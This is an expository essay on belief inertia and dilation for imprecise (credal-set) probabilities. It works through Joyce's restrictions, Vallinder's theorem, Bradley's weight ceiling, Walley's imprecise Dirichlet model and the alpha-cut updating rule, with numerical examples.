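Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two strategies for avoiding or reducing dilation. One is to change the rule for updating a credal set, and the other is to allow only credal sets that cannot dilate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their paper in support of Joyce's point about intervals. White's puzzle suggests what drawbacks each strategy would have.

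An update rule that discards members that predicted the evidence badly, as alpha-cut does, would discard none here, because every member gave the label that Mark saw a probability of exactly 1/2. A rule that kept Mark's credence in heads at 0.5 would also have to move his credence in X to 0.5, since he now knows that X is true if and only if the coin landed heads. Topey's objection to that change would then apply.

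To rule out dilation entirely by restricting his credal sets, Mark would have to give up imprecise credences in all propositions like X. If his range for X were [0.6, 0.9], seeing "X" would move his range for heads to [0.6, 0.9] and seeing "not X" would move it to [0.1, 0.4]. Neither contains 0.5, so this is not dilation. But Jack could instead write "X is true and this lottery ticket wins" on the coin, where the ticket has a known chance of 2/3 and is independent of X. Mark's range for the combined proposition is [0.4, 0.6], so his credence in heads would dilate to [0.4, 0.6] whichever side landed facing up. With a suitable ticket, the same method works for any range that contains more than one value, if necessary with not X in place of X.

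According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele (2016) suggest that Good's result about the value of information partly holds for imprecise credences.

### Dilation and inertia

Dilation differs from belief inertia because it widens a range that was narrow, rather than leaving a wide one unchanged. The thousand tosses pulled every beta prior towards one half, but in White's puzzle a single observation spreads the members of the set out by moving them in opposite directions.

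The two problems can combine. Once Mark has seen "X", every member gives heads and X the same probability. Suppose his range for X was (0, 1), and he then receives evidence that is ten times as likely if X is true as if it is false, and that bears on heads only through X. His credence in heads began at exactly 0.5, but his ranges for heads and X now both stay at (0, 1), as the component's did, however much evidence of this kind he collects.

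Excluding extreme members helps much less with dilation than with inertia. Cutting the range for X from (0, 1) to [0.1, 0.9] lets Mark learn about X, but his credence in heads still dilates from 0.5 to [0.1, 0.9] when he sees the coin. Even a range of [0.49, 0.51] for X would produce a small dilation.

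## Does it help to exclude strongly biased priors, as Joyce considered?

For the component from a sound or a faulty batch, excluding extreme members prevents inertia. A range of [0.1, 0.9] narrows as the component passes more tests, whereas (0, 1) never does. Bradley describes the same remedy for the coin of unknown bias as a common suggestion, and finds it in the work of Joyce, Susanna Rinard, Aidan Lyon, Daniel Lassiter, and Clinton Castro and Casey Hart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard concludes from the problem of inertia that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

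### Joyce's two restrictions

Joyce's version, as Vallinder reports it from the 2010 paper, restricts the members' densities over the coin's chance of heads in two ways.

The first restriction excludes any density that is zero over a subinterval of chances. Conditioning multiplies the density at each chance by the likelihood of the evidence there, so a density that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose a member's density is uniform over chances from 0.7 to 0.9 and zero elsewhere. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its probability for heads on the next toss is about 0.701, and no further evidence can take it below 0.7, even if the coin is fair.

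The second restriction requires the probability that each member gives to heads before the first toss to lie inside some interval (c−, c+), where c− is greater than 0 and c+ is less than 1. This is meant to exclude members that start out virtually certain of heads or of tails.

With both restrictions, the range is supposed to shrink as the tosses accumulate, leaving only values close to one half after 500 heads and 500 tails. Joyce offers this route to people who like imprecise credences but do not share his evidentialism. He does not take it himself because, on his view, the credal set of someone who knows nothing about the coin should include even a density with a gap in it and one that makes heads almost certain, since she has no evidence against either.

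### Why Joyce accepts inertia

Joyce thinks that a person who knows nothing about the coin's bias also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her opinions. In his words, "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about what the data would show, and she has no determinate views of that kind.

This is convincing for the vacuous prior, which contains members that respond to a run of heads by expecting tails, but less so for the coin as Joyce describes it. Every member of that set is a distribution over a fixed chance, so the members agree about which direction a head should move the agent's credence and disagree only about how far. That disagreement is still enough to support Joyce's conclusion, because if she has no view at all about how far a thousand tosses should move her credence, no result can confine it to a narrow range.

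Vallinder grants that Joyce's attitude may be reasonable for this coin, which he considers a contrived example, but he argues that inertia affects far more than coins. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, raises another problem with accepting inertia. People sometimes become aware of a possibility they had never considered. If beliefs can be inert, a person's state of belief may depend on whether this happens before or after she receives the same evidence. Xu finds this hard to accept.

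*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma for evidentialists, in which both inertia and the ways of escaping it appear to conflict with evidentialism. The more basic problem with Joyce's two restrictions is that they do not remove inertia.

### Vallinder's theorem

Take any record of h heads in n tosses, any interval (c−, c+) that stops short of 0 and 1, and any value r inside that interval. Vallinder's Theorem 1 states that some density over the coin's chance meets three conditions:

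1. Before the tosses, it gives heads a probability inside (c−, c+).
2. After the tosses, it gives heads a probability of exactly r.
3. It gives positive probability to every subinterval of chances.

The first and third conditions are Joyce's restrictions, so this density belongs to a permitted member. Since r can be any value in the interval, the interval still contains every value after the tosses that it did before.

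Beta priors are enough for the proof. Their two parameters, a = s·m and b = s(1 − m), act like counts of heads and tails from earlier tosses. The probability of heads is initially a/(a + b), and after h heads in n tosses it is (a + h)/(a + b + n).

The third condition takes care of itself, because the density of a beta prior is positive at every chance strictly between 0 and 1. To meet the second condition, set (a + h)/(a + b + n) equal to r and solve for a:

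a = (r(b + n) − h) / (1 − r).

This leaves only b to choose. Substituting this value of a into the first condition shows that b must be greater than each of two numbers:

(1 − c−)(h − rn) / (r − c−) and (1 − c+)(h − rn) / (r − c+).

The record, the interval and r determine both numbers, and the three conditions set no upper limit on b. Any sufficiently large b therefore satisfies them, which completes the proof.

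In terms of mean and weight, this is the argument that kept the range at (0, 1) for the thousand tosses. A beta prior that ends at r must have started with the mean

m = r + (r·n − h) / s.

This mean approaches r as s grows, so for a heavy enough prior it lies inside the permitted interval.

### Nine hundred heads

Suppose that c− is 0.1 and c+ is 0.9, and that the coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000. A permitted member can still give heads a probability of only 0.2 after these tosses. A beta prior that does so must have started with a mean of 0.2 − 700/s, where s is its weight, and this mean is above 0.1 as long as s is more than 7,000. For example, a prior with mean 0.11 and weight 7,778 starts with about 856 imaginary heads and 6,922 imaginary tails. The tosses bring these totals to about 1,756 and 7,022, which gives heads a probability of about 0.2.

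The table gives the weight a permitted beta prior needs to end at various values, for this record and for one ten times as long.

| Probability of heads after the tosses | Weight needed after 900 heads in 1,000 | Weight needed after 9,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | over 79,000 | over 790,000 |
| 0.2 | over 7,000 | over 70,000 |
| 0.5 | over 1,000 | over 10,000 |
| 0.8 | over 143 | over 1,429 |

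All these values remain in the range after either record, because the restrictions do not limit the weight.

The second restriction was meant to exclude members that assign near-certainty to something without evidence. The prior with mean 0.11 and weight 7,778 does this for the coin's chance of heads, putting more than 99% of its probability on chances between 0.10 and 0.12, though it does not assign near-certainty to either result of the next toss. A prior with the same mean and a weight of 2 spreads its probability much more widely, and the same tosses raise its probability of heads to about 0.90. Both priors pass the restriction because they give heads the same probability on the first toss.

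This also explains why a similar restriction worked for the component. There, all the members assigned the same probability to each kind of component passing a test, so a member's starting credence determined how the results would change it. For the coin, the same tosses can change two members' credences quite differently even if those credences start out equal.

### What the restrictions achieve

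In the original example, Vallinder distinguishes the problem of maximal imprecision, where the range covers everything from 0 to 1, from the problem of inertia. He thinks Joyce's restrictions solve the first problem but not the second. The remaining inertia is somewhat milder, because the range can change after the evidence, although the new range must contain the old one. A person who starts with (0.1, 0.9) can therefore never locate the coin's chance more precisely than she did before the first toss.

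If her set contains only beta priors, the new range is, apart from its endpoints, the smallest interval that covers both (0.1, 0.9) and the observed frequency of heads. After 500 or 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is still (0.1, 0.9). After 950 heads, it widens to (0.1, 0.95), because the lighter priors move up towards the observed frequency while the heavier ones hardly move.

The restrictions help even less if the set contains every density that satisfies them, not just the beta priors. One such density puts almost half its probability very close to a chance of heads of 0.99, almost half very close to a chance of one in a million, and a tiny remainder over all the other chances. The remainder satisfies the first restriction, and the initial probability for heads, about 0.495, satisfies the second. The probability of a head followed by a tail is 0.0099 if the chance of heads is 0.99,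 but about 0.000001 if it is one in a million. If the first two tosses produce one head and one tail, they therefore favour 0.99 by nearly ten thousand to one, and the density's probability for heads rises to about 0.99.

Its mirror image, which divides its probability between a chance of 0.01 and a chance very close to 1, ends at about 0.01. Similar members can reach any value between 0 and 1 after any record with at least one head and one tail, if their second hypothesis is extreme enough and their remainder small enough. So maximal imprecision returns once the coin has landed both heads and tails. Vallinder's theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to values inside the initial interval. He is right that the restrictions deal with maximal imprecision in the credal set before the tosses, but they do not do so in the set of all permitted densities afterwards.

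### Limiting the ratio of the two parameters

Vallinder notes that his theorem defeats only one set of restrictions and that another might succeed. As an example, he suggests a credal set containing every beta prior whose parameters satisfy

b/k ≤ a ≤ k·b

for some fixed number k. With this set, he claims, inductive learning will be possible. The claim appears in the penultimate draft of his paper, and Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, his doctoral thesis, repeats it along with the theorem and the proof. He gives no argument for it in either place.

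A short calculation, which is not Vallinder's, shows that the claim is false. The ratio a/b equals m/(1 − m), whatever the weight. Limiting the ratio to between 1/k and k therefore limits the mean to between 1/(k + 1) and k/(k + 1) but leaves the weight unrestricted. If k is 9, the permitted means run from 0.1 to 0.9, which is Joyce's second restriction with the endpoints included. The prior with mean 0.11 and weight 7,778 passes, because its b is about 8.1 times its a, but it still gives heads a probability of 0.2 after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses.

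Vallinder's proof gives the same result for every k above 1, since it uses only beta priors and the new rule admits every beta prior with a mean inside the interval. Multiplying a beta prior's parameters a and b by the same number can make it arbitrarily resistant to evidence without changing their ratio, and therefore without changing its mean.

Setting k to 1, the strictest possible limit, does not help either. Every member then has a mean of exactly 0.5, much as in Joyce's bag of paired coins. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mean is close to 0.9 for the lightest priors and still close to 0.5 for the heaviest. A person who began with an exact credence of 0.5 now has the range (0.5, 0.9).

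If all the priors have the same modest weight, the range after conditioning is narrow with or without the ratio rule. With a weight of 10 and a k of 9, the 900 heads give a range from about 0.892 to 0.900, compared with about 0.891 to 0.901 without the rule. The rule can therefore look effective when the narrow range is mostly due to the modest weight. Bradley concludes that, in general, excluding extreme means is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning, and that priors with large weights cause the trouble. This suggests limiting the weight directly.

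### Strengthening the first restriction

Joyce's first restriction fails for a different reason, but a stronger version would work. The restriction requires each member to give some probability to every subinterval of chances, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. A stronger version could set a fixed minimum, requiring every subinterval to receive a probability of at least one hundredth of its length. The chances between 0.8 and 0.9, for example, would have to receive a total probability of at least 0.001.

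Every permitted member would then be equivalent to a mixture of 1% the uniform density and 99% some other density. The uniform density gives each possible number of heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of 1 in 1,001. If the other density is concentrated around a chance of 0.2, it gives exactly 900 heads a probability of less than 1 in 10^498. Conditioning on 900 heads would therefore transfer practically all the member's probability to the uniform part. The other density can keep its influence only if it gave the record a reasonably high probability, which requires it to favour chances near 0.9. Whatever the other density is, the member gives heads a probability between about 0.87 and 0.93 after conditioning.

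This works because every member then has an alternative that the evidence can move its probability to. If the minimum is fixed, no second restriction is needed.

However, the stronger rule excludes the beta prior with mean one half and weight 4, which responds quickly to evidence, merely because its density falls towards zero at both ends. The rule also requires someone to choose a minimum density, and a person who knows nothing about a coin has no evidence for choosing one hundredth over one thousandth. An evidentialist who rejects Joyce's original restrictions would have the same reason to reject this one.

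### Required or merely permitted

An imprecise Bayesian might be able to borrow a better rule from precise Bayesians, who also have to deal with stubborn priors. Suppose a precise Bayesian holds that any prior satisfying Joyce's two restrictions is permissible. By Vallinder's theorem, she must also accept that one may respond to any given record of tosses by changing one's credence as little as one likes. The most permissive subjectivists would accept this, but most other people would call it a failure to respond to the evidence. The imprecise Bayesian could keep such priors out of her credal set by the same principle that these people use to condemn them.

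Vallinder replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet formulated a suitable principle. The principal principle is too weak. It requires a person to match her credence to the chance when she knows it, which does not exclude a stubborn prior about a coin whose chance she does not know. The reflection principle is also too weak, while the principle of indifference is too strong.

Vallinder distinguishes permitting stubborn priors, as a precise Bayesian might, from requiring them, as Joyce's evidentialism does. The 900 heads illustrate the difference. A precise Bayesian who chooses a prior with a mean of one half and a weight of 2 ends with a credence of about 0.90 in heads, and the heavier priors she could have chosen don't affect this result. If an imprecise Bayesian must include every prior that passes Joyce's restrictions, one member of her set ends at 0.2 and others end lower, no matter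 how many reach 0.90.

The requirement is a serious problem for Joyce because it comes from his evidentialism. It is less of a problem for those to whom he offered the two restrictions, since anyone who adopts the restrictions has already given up that evidentialism. Someone who excludes some priors for being biased is also free to exclude others for learning too slowly.

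## Does it help to exclude priors that learn too slowly?

Bradley excludes only the priors with the largest weights, a remedy he calls "learning by ignoring the stubborn". For the coin of unknown bias, the credal set then contains every beta prior whose weight is at most some limit s, whatever its mean. The range for heads on the first toss is still (0, 1), because the prior means still take every value in that interval.

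After h heads in n tosses, a prior with mean m and weight s gives heads a probability of (s·m + h)/(s + n). As m runs from 0 to 1, this covers the range from

h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s).

Reducing the weight of the priors raises the bottom of the range and lowers the top, so the heaviest priors in the set determine the range's width, which is s/(n + s) for a weight ceiling of s and n tosses. With a ceiling of 2, 900 heads in 1,000 tosses give a range from about 0.898 to 0.900, and no heads in 1,000 give a range from 0 to about 0.002. The ceiling excludes the prior with mean 0.11 and weight 7,778, which satisfied Joyce's restrictions but still gave heads a probability of 0.2 after 900 heads.

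| Ceiling s | Range after 900 heads in 1,000 | Range after no heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 to 0.900 | 0 to 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.898 to 0.900 | 0 to 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.891 to 0.901 | 0 to 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.818 to 0.909 | 0 to 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.450 to 0.950 | 0 to 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 to 0.991 | 0 to 0.909 |

The width falls to zero as n grows, so a credal set with any finite ceiling is strongly informative in Bradley's sense. But the range can narrow very slowly. With a ceiling of 10,000 (last row), it is still nearly as wide as it was before the first toss, so the value of the remedy depends mostly on the choice of s.

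Bradley uses the result to correct some claims about inertia. Castro and Hart had said that a person whose range for heads is (0, 1) must keep that range whatever the evidence. The philosopher Sarah Moss had concluded that rational people should not have maximally imprecise credences, because such credences sometimes prevent learning. The ceiling shows that a range of (0, 1) does not by itself prevent learning.

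### The bag of marbles

The model is older than the philosophical debate. It comes from Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), in which somebody who knows nothing about the contents of a closed bag of coloured marbles draws from it and wants to predict the colour of the next marble. She can't list the possible colours in advance, so Walley requires that her conclusions not depend on the list she uses.

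His solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, extends the beta priors to more than two categories. A Dirichlet prior has a weight s and a mean for each colour, and the means add up to 1. The credal set contains every Dirichlet prior with the chosen weight. If a of the n marbles drawn so far are red, the range for red on the next draw is from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s), as for the coin. In the tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) suggests thinking of s as a number of additional observations with unknown results. Counting none of them as red gives the lower probability, and counting all of them as red gives the upper probability.

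Suppose the first six marbles are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s equal to 2, the range for red is 0.125 to 0.375, the same as in a software example by Lee. A precise Bayesian with a uniform prior over the bag's possible compositions would give red a probability of 2/(6 + K), where K is the number of colours on her list. That probability is 0.25 if she lists just "red" and "not red", and about 0.12 if she lists the eleven basic colour terms of English.

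The imprecise model avoids this because of how Dirichlet priors behave when someone merges categories. If she counts scarlet and crimson marbles together as red, the count and mean for red are the sums of those for the two shades, and the weight stays the same. The mean for red can still be anything between 0 and 1, so the range for red is the same whether she merges the shades before or after applying the model.

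Walley fixes the weight at s, whereas Bradley allows every weight up to s. This makes no difference to the range for the next draw, because a smaller weight always gives a narrower range that lies inside the range for a larger weight. Bernard treats this nesting as a general property of the model. But de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz, in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities* (2017), report that nesting fails for the original version of the model that predicts future observations directly, and they offer a modified version.

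### Coherence, learning and invariance

Bradley defends the ceiling as part of a larger argument about rational credences. He wants them to be coherent, to allow learning from evidence, and to be invariant, meaning that they don't depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem. He argues that a precise credence can't fully satisfy all three requirements, and that credal sets do better.

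Coherence concerns sure loss, which comes from accepting bets that together lose money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti's stricter version assumes that a person who won't buy a bet at some price will sell it at any higher price. Suppose her lower probabilities for heads and for tails are both 0.3. She won't pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, so she has to sell one for 45 cents, and the same goes for tails. If she sells both, she collects 90 cents and pays out a dollar whichever way the coin lands. Under this assumption, only precise credences that obey the probability axioms avoid sure loss.

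Walley's version allows her to refuse both sides of a bet. The bets she accepts must never add up to a sure loss, and she must accept any combination of bets that is certain to make money. The lower probabilities of any credal set meet this standard, so those of Bradley's set do too. According to Bernard, updating every prior in the set by Bayes's rule also keeps her later probabilities coherent with her earlier ones.

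Bradley uses "learning" to mean that a person's credence converges, with probability 1, on the best credence to have, such as the coin's actual chance of heads. He points out that learning is always relative to a particular proposition. One of Bernard's examples shows why this matters for the imprecise Dirichlet model. If 100 draws produce no red marbles and s is 1, the probability of red on the next draw ranges only from 0 to 0.01, but the probability that more than one marble in a thousand is red still ranges from 0 to 0.905. (Bernard's slide gives these bounds for the opposite hypothesis, for which they should be 0.095 and 1.) The second range is so wide because a bag with one red marble in a thousand would produce no red in 100 draws about nine times in ten, so the draws hardly test the hypothesis.

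Invariance is the least familiar requirement, and Bradley explains it with a puzzle from van Fraassen. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to two metres, and a person has to decide how confident to be that the next box will have a side of at most one metre. She has no reason to favour either half of the range, so 1/2 seems right. But these are also the boxes whose faces have an area of at most one square metre, and the areas range up to four square metres. She has no reason to favour any of the four one-square-metre bands either, which makes the answer 1/4.

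Some defenders of precise credences reply that the description she receives determines which quantity to use. If someone tells her about side lengths, she should spread her credence evenly over side lengths and work out her credences about areas from that. This gives a definite answer, but two people who know the same things about the factory can reach different answers if they heard different descriptions of it.

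With the imprecise Dirichlet model, her range for "at most one metre" starts at (0, 1) under both descriptions. Suppose three of the next ten boxes are that small. With s equal to 2, the range becomes 3/12 to 5/12, whether she sorts the boxes into two bands by side length or four bands by area. A uniform prior gives 4/12 with two bands and 4/14 with four. The drawback of the model's consistency is that the starting range gives her no guidance about the first box.

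### What the impossibility results show

Bradley begins with the most extreme demand for invariance, that a credence should stay the same under every transformation of the possibilities. No precise credence can meet this demand. For two tosses, one transformation leaves "two heads" as it is and turns "heads then tails" into "two heads". It therefore turns "heads on the first toss" into "two heads", so these must be equally probable. That means "heads then tails" must have probability 0. The same reasoning gives each of the other three sequences probability 0, but the four probabilities must add up to 1.

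A weaker requirement is that a credence should stay the same under any permutation of the possible sequences. Precise credences can satisfy this only if they don't learn from the tosses. For ten tosses, each of the 1,024 sequences must have the same probability. After nine heads, the two remaining sequences are still equally probable, so the credence in a tenth head is still 1/2. Bradley credits this observation to Rudolf Carnap.

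For credal sets, the answer depends on whether each member has to be invariant or only the set as a whole. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) calls the first strong invariance and the second weak invariance. Joyce's bag of paired coins requires strong invariance, because the person knows that heads and tails are symmetrical. In White's puzzle, Mark's credal set is only weakly invariant, since swapping X and not X changes most of its members but not the set.

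No credal set is strongly invariant under every transformation, for the same reason that no precise credence is. Only the vacuous prior is weakly invariant under all of them, so complete invariance rules out learning even under Walley's weaker standard of coherence.

Bradley concludes that complete invariance was too much to ask for. He settles for representation insensitivity, which requires only that relabelling, merging or splitting the observation categories leave credences unchanged. A precise credence cannot meet even this requirement. If swapping the categories' labels must not change credences, the categories must have equal probabilities, but splitting a category changes those probabilities, as it did for the urn of unknown colours and the box factory.

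The imprecise Dirichlet model weakly satisfies representation insensitivity. It also meets Walley's standard of coherence, and its range for the next observation narrows to the true chance. The result depends on one strong symmetry: the order of the observations makes no difference to any prior in the set. Bradley takes the proof from de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* also describes the model as independent of representation in its domain.

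This is a good argument for using a credal set, but not for using Walley's in particular. De Cooman and colleagues show that infinitely many systems of inference satisfy both representation insensitivity and specificity, a related principle that says a question about a few categories should have the same answer in a model that covers only those categories. Researchers had conjectured that the imprecise Dirichlet models were the only such systems. Other rivals include Coolen and Augustin's method in *Learning from multinomial data* (2005), which makes no assumption about the number of categories. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) presents a model based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which is another theory of lower and upper probabilities. The requirements also don't determine s, since the imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies them for every finite value.

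### Choosing the ceiling

If s is close to zero, a person learns too quickly. After drawing a single red marble, she is almost certain that every marble in the bag is red. If s is unlimited, belief inertia returns. According to Bernard, Walley's work suggested a value between 1 and 2, mostly based on problems with two or a few categories.

The main argument for these values is that the model's range should include the answers of other reasonable methods. In Bernard's example, a process has eight successes in ten trials, and the question is whether the chance of success is above one half. Classical statisticians would calculate how probable a result this good is if the chance is exactly one half. Their answer can range from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on when they planned to stop the trials and whether they count results exactly as good as the observed one. With s equal to 1, the model's probability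 that the chance is at most one half has the same lower and upper limits. Bernard calls a general version of this result a strong argument for making s at least 1.

The case for 2 is similar, since a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads is a beta prior with weight 2 and a smaller ceiling would exclude it. Bernard also found that s must be at least 2 for the model to include a uniform prior for an unknown average when there are many possible values. But he doesn't apply the argument to every standard prior. He rejects uniform priors over the compositions of a bag with K colours, which have weight K, when K is large, because they give unreasonable results.

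These arguments only show that s should not be too small. The stubborn priors are those with a large s, and Bernard excludes them because a large s makes the conclusions too weak to be useful. He says that the choice of s is "not settled yet" and lists a principle for an upper limit among the problems still to solve. So the upper limit, which is what prevents inertia, has the least independent support.

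Another approach is to decide how quickly the range should narrow. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) describes the common practice of choosing s so that the first observation halves the range, and acknowledges that this is subjective. For the coin, it gives s = 1. The paper compares two unknown quantities using a sample of each, and for that problem the rule gives (s² + 2s)/(s + 1)² = 1/2, so s is about 0.41. The same rule therefore sets different ceilings for different problems.

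Bradley thinks that s should reflect a person's attitude to epistemic risk, which is how willing she is to risk error by drawing conclusions early. Castro and Hart argue that someone who objects to arbitrary credences can't exclude any prior that her evidence permits, however large its weight. Bradley replies that she could adopt a further principle that sets a positive minimum for her lower probability for heads after some specified evidence. For example, if the minimum is 0.5 after ten heads in ten tosses, then 10/(10 + s) must be at least 0.5, so s can be at most 10.

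This removes the arbitrariness only if her attitude to risk is a good reason for choosing 0.5 over 0.4. Bradley can defend excluding the anti-inductive priors by pointing to what she knows about coins, but nothing she knows about this coin determines s. He accepts that two people with the same evidence may use different ceilings, and thinks demanding a single answer is too strict.

A low ceiling can also be wrong for someone who has relevant knowledge. Suppose an ordinary coin from a shopkeeper's till lands heads eight times in ten. With a ceiling of 2, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 0.67 to 0.83, which excludes one half. Someone with experience of coins should not accept that range, because her experience supports a heavy prior close to one half.

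Engineers have met the same problem with rare failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies cases in which one cause makes several components fail together, and concludes that the model with s equal to 2 "learns too fast from the data in case of zero counts". Suppose experts put the probability of a given failure between 0.02 and 0.05, and ten trials produce none. With s equal to 2, both bounds fall to a sixth of their values, to about 0.003 and 0.008. Yet if the chance of failure were 0.03, ten trials would produce no failures about three times in four. The paper favours using an interval of values for s when there is substantial prior information.

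### Data that contradict the prior

The experts in that example had an opinion before the trials, and the trials might have contradicted it. Statisticians call such a contradiction prior-data conflict. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, argues that it should make people more cautious, since it may be unclear whether their prior opinion was mistaken or something went wrong in collecting the data. But beta and Dirichlet priors usually just average the prior opinion and the data, which he says gives "a false certainty".

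A credal set whose priors all have the same weight also has this fault. In *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) consider somebody who expects between 40% and 70% of trials to succeed. The middle column below shows how six trials change her range if all her priors have weight 5.

| Successes in six trials | Weight fixed at 5 | Weights from 1 to 5 |
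|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.455 to 0.591 | 0.455 to 0.591 |
| 6 | 0.727 to 0.864 | 0.727 to 0.957 |

With the fixed weight, the range has the same width in both rows, about 0.14, although six successes in six should surprise her. If the chance of success were 0.55, this would happen less than 3% of the time. The right-hand column uses a solution from Walley's 1991 book, which lets the weights vary as well as the means. Three successes agree with her expectations, and the lighter priors add nothing to the range. After six successes, the light priors move further towards the data than the heavy ones, and the range widens to 0.23.

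Bradley's credal set also contains light and heavy priors, but its width after n tosses is s/(n + s) whatever the result. Its prior means cover everything between 0 and 1, so no observed frequency can contradict them all. This is reasonable for somebody who had no expectations. The ceiling becomes a problem for somebody with an informed range of means, because the widening in the table comes from the heavier priors. If she lowered the ceiling from 5 to 2, the range after six successes would be only 0.11 wide. She would learn faster but get much less warning that her expectations and the data disagree.

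Walter and colleagues are not satisfied with Walley's solution either. They object that the extra width appears as soon as the observed frequency leaves the expected range, however few trials there have been. After one trial the frequency is 0 or 1, so a single trial nearly always counts as a conflict. They also object that a large s has conflicting effects. It gives a person's prior opinion more influence, which should make her more confident when the data support that opinion, but it also widens her range.

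They consider other shapes for the set of priors, and a method that averages the conclusions of an informed model and an uninformed one using a range of weights. Walter and Augustin had already studied the problem for a more general class of models in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009). In *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016), Walter and Coolen proposed sets of priors that give a wider range when the data conflict with the prior and a narrower one when the two agree strongly. All these methods require the analyst to make other choices besides s.

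### Observations whose order matters

The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect what a person should conclude. This is often reasonable for coins and marbles, but less reasonable for a machine that wears out.

Suppose a machine succeeds in its first 500 runs and fails in the next 500. With s equal to 2, the model gives the probability of success on the next run a range from 0.499 to 0.501. It would give the same range if the successes and failures had come in any other order, because it uses only the totals. Anyone who looks at the record can see that the machine has probably broken, so the range is very misleading. A lower ceiling on s would only make it narrower.

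Bradley acknowledges that the model needs data with the right structure, and notes that researchers have developed weaker versions of exchangeability and extended some of them to credal sets. One option is to count runs that follow a success separately from runs that follow a failure. In the example, 499 runs followed a failure and all of them failed. Applying the model to those runs alone gives a probability of success on the next run ranging from 0 to about 0.004. If the machine had alternated between success and failure, with a failure on the last run, the same method would give a range from about 0.996 to 1.

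This works only if the person has chosen the right pattern to look for. If she is unsure whether order matters, her credal set may need to include priors that predict a change at some particular point. One of them might match a beta prior of weight 2 for the first thousand runs, then predict quite different behaviour after that. Its predictions would adjust quickly during those runs, but the results would not affect its prediction for the next one. A ceiling on s does not exclude such a prior, because s measures only how slowly a beta prior responds. The remedy can also fail when order is irrelevant, if there is any chance that she records a result wrongly.

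## Does it help to discard priors that predicted the evidence badly?

If there is any chance of recording errors, even priors of modest weight can remain extreme despite the evidence. Cattaneo's *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* describes a person who receives reports of seven successes in nine trials. Her priors all have a weight of 1, and their means take every value between 0 and 1. Her lower probability for success on the next trial is 0.7 if she knows that the reports are correct, but 0 if each report has any chance of being wrong.

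The priors responsible have means extremely close to 0. Suppose one report in a hundred is wrong. If every trial failed, the probability of seven false reports of success would be less than one in a trillion. But under a prior with a mean of 1 in 10^20, even one real success is far less probable than that. After conditioning on the reports, it is therefore almost certain under this prior that all seven were wrong, and success on the next trial remains almost impossible.

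This prior has the same weight as the others, so a ceiling on prior weight does not exclude it. Unlike the others, it predicted the reports very badly. Memberwise conditioning ignores this, but some other update rules take it into account.

*Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) points out that philosophers' strong arguments for conditioning concern single probability functions, so they may not rule out a different update rule for sets. Van Fraassen showed that, for a single function, conditioning is the only rule that makes the evidence certain and does not depend on how one represents the possibilities. The 2009 paper gives examples in which other rules for sets also meet both requirements.

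### From a fixed threshold to the alpha-cut

Bradley and Steele considered changing the update rule to deal with dilation. The simplest change would be to discard every prior that assigned the evidence a probability below a fixed threshold, say 0.01, and condition the rest.

Discarding every prior that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold can empty the whole set. If a person knows that a lottery with 1,000 tickets is fair, every prior in her set gives each ticket a probability of 0.001, so a threshold above 0.001 discards them all whichever ticket wins. The same happens with a long record of coin tosses, since no distribution over the coin's chance of heads gives a particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails a probability above 1 in 10^301.

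She could avoid such tiny probabilities by applying the threshold after each toss, but then the order of the tosses would matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a beta prior has mean 0.22 and weight 2. If the first toss lands heads and the second tails, the prior gives these results probabilities of 0.22 and 0.52, so she keeps it. If tails comes first, the prior gives tails 0.78 but then gives heads only 0.15, so she discards it.

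In 1993, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied a maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the priors that assigned the evidence the highest probability in the set and conditions them on it. This rule prevents inertia. If a set contains every distribution over a coin's chance of heads, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses leave only the distribution that assigned probability 1 to a chance of one half.

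However, the rule also removes nearly all the imprecision. After a single head, the only prior left is the one that gave heads probability 1 on every toss. If the next toss lands tails, the person cannot condition on it, because that prior gave it probability 0.

The alpha-cut is a compromise between this rule and memberwise conditioning. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number α between 0 and 1.
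2. For each member p, take the probability p(E) that it gave the evidence E before E arrived.
3. Find the upper probability of E, which is the top of the range of these values.
4. Discard every member whose p(E) is less than α times that upper probability.
5. Condition each remaining member on E.

When α is close to 0, the rule discards almost nothing and approaches memberwise conditioning. As α nears 1, it keeps only members that predicted the evidence almost as well as the best member did. Because the rule compares members with the best in the set, at least one survives if any member gave the evidence a positive probability.

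In the example of the misreported trials, Cattaneo uses an α of 0.01. The lower probability of success is then 0.701 if the reports are certain, 0.704 if one in a hundred is wrong and 0.727 if one in ten is wrong. It no longer drops to 0 as soon as an error becomes possible. Cattaneo proves that, for any fixed α, small changes in a credal set never cause a sudden jump in the result.

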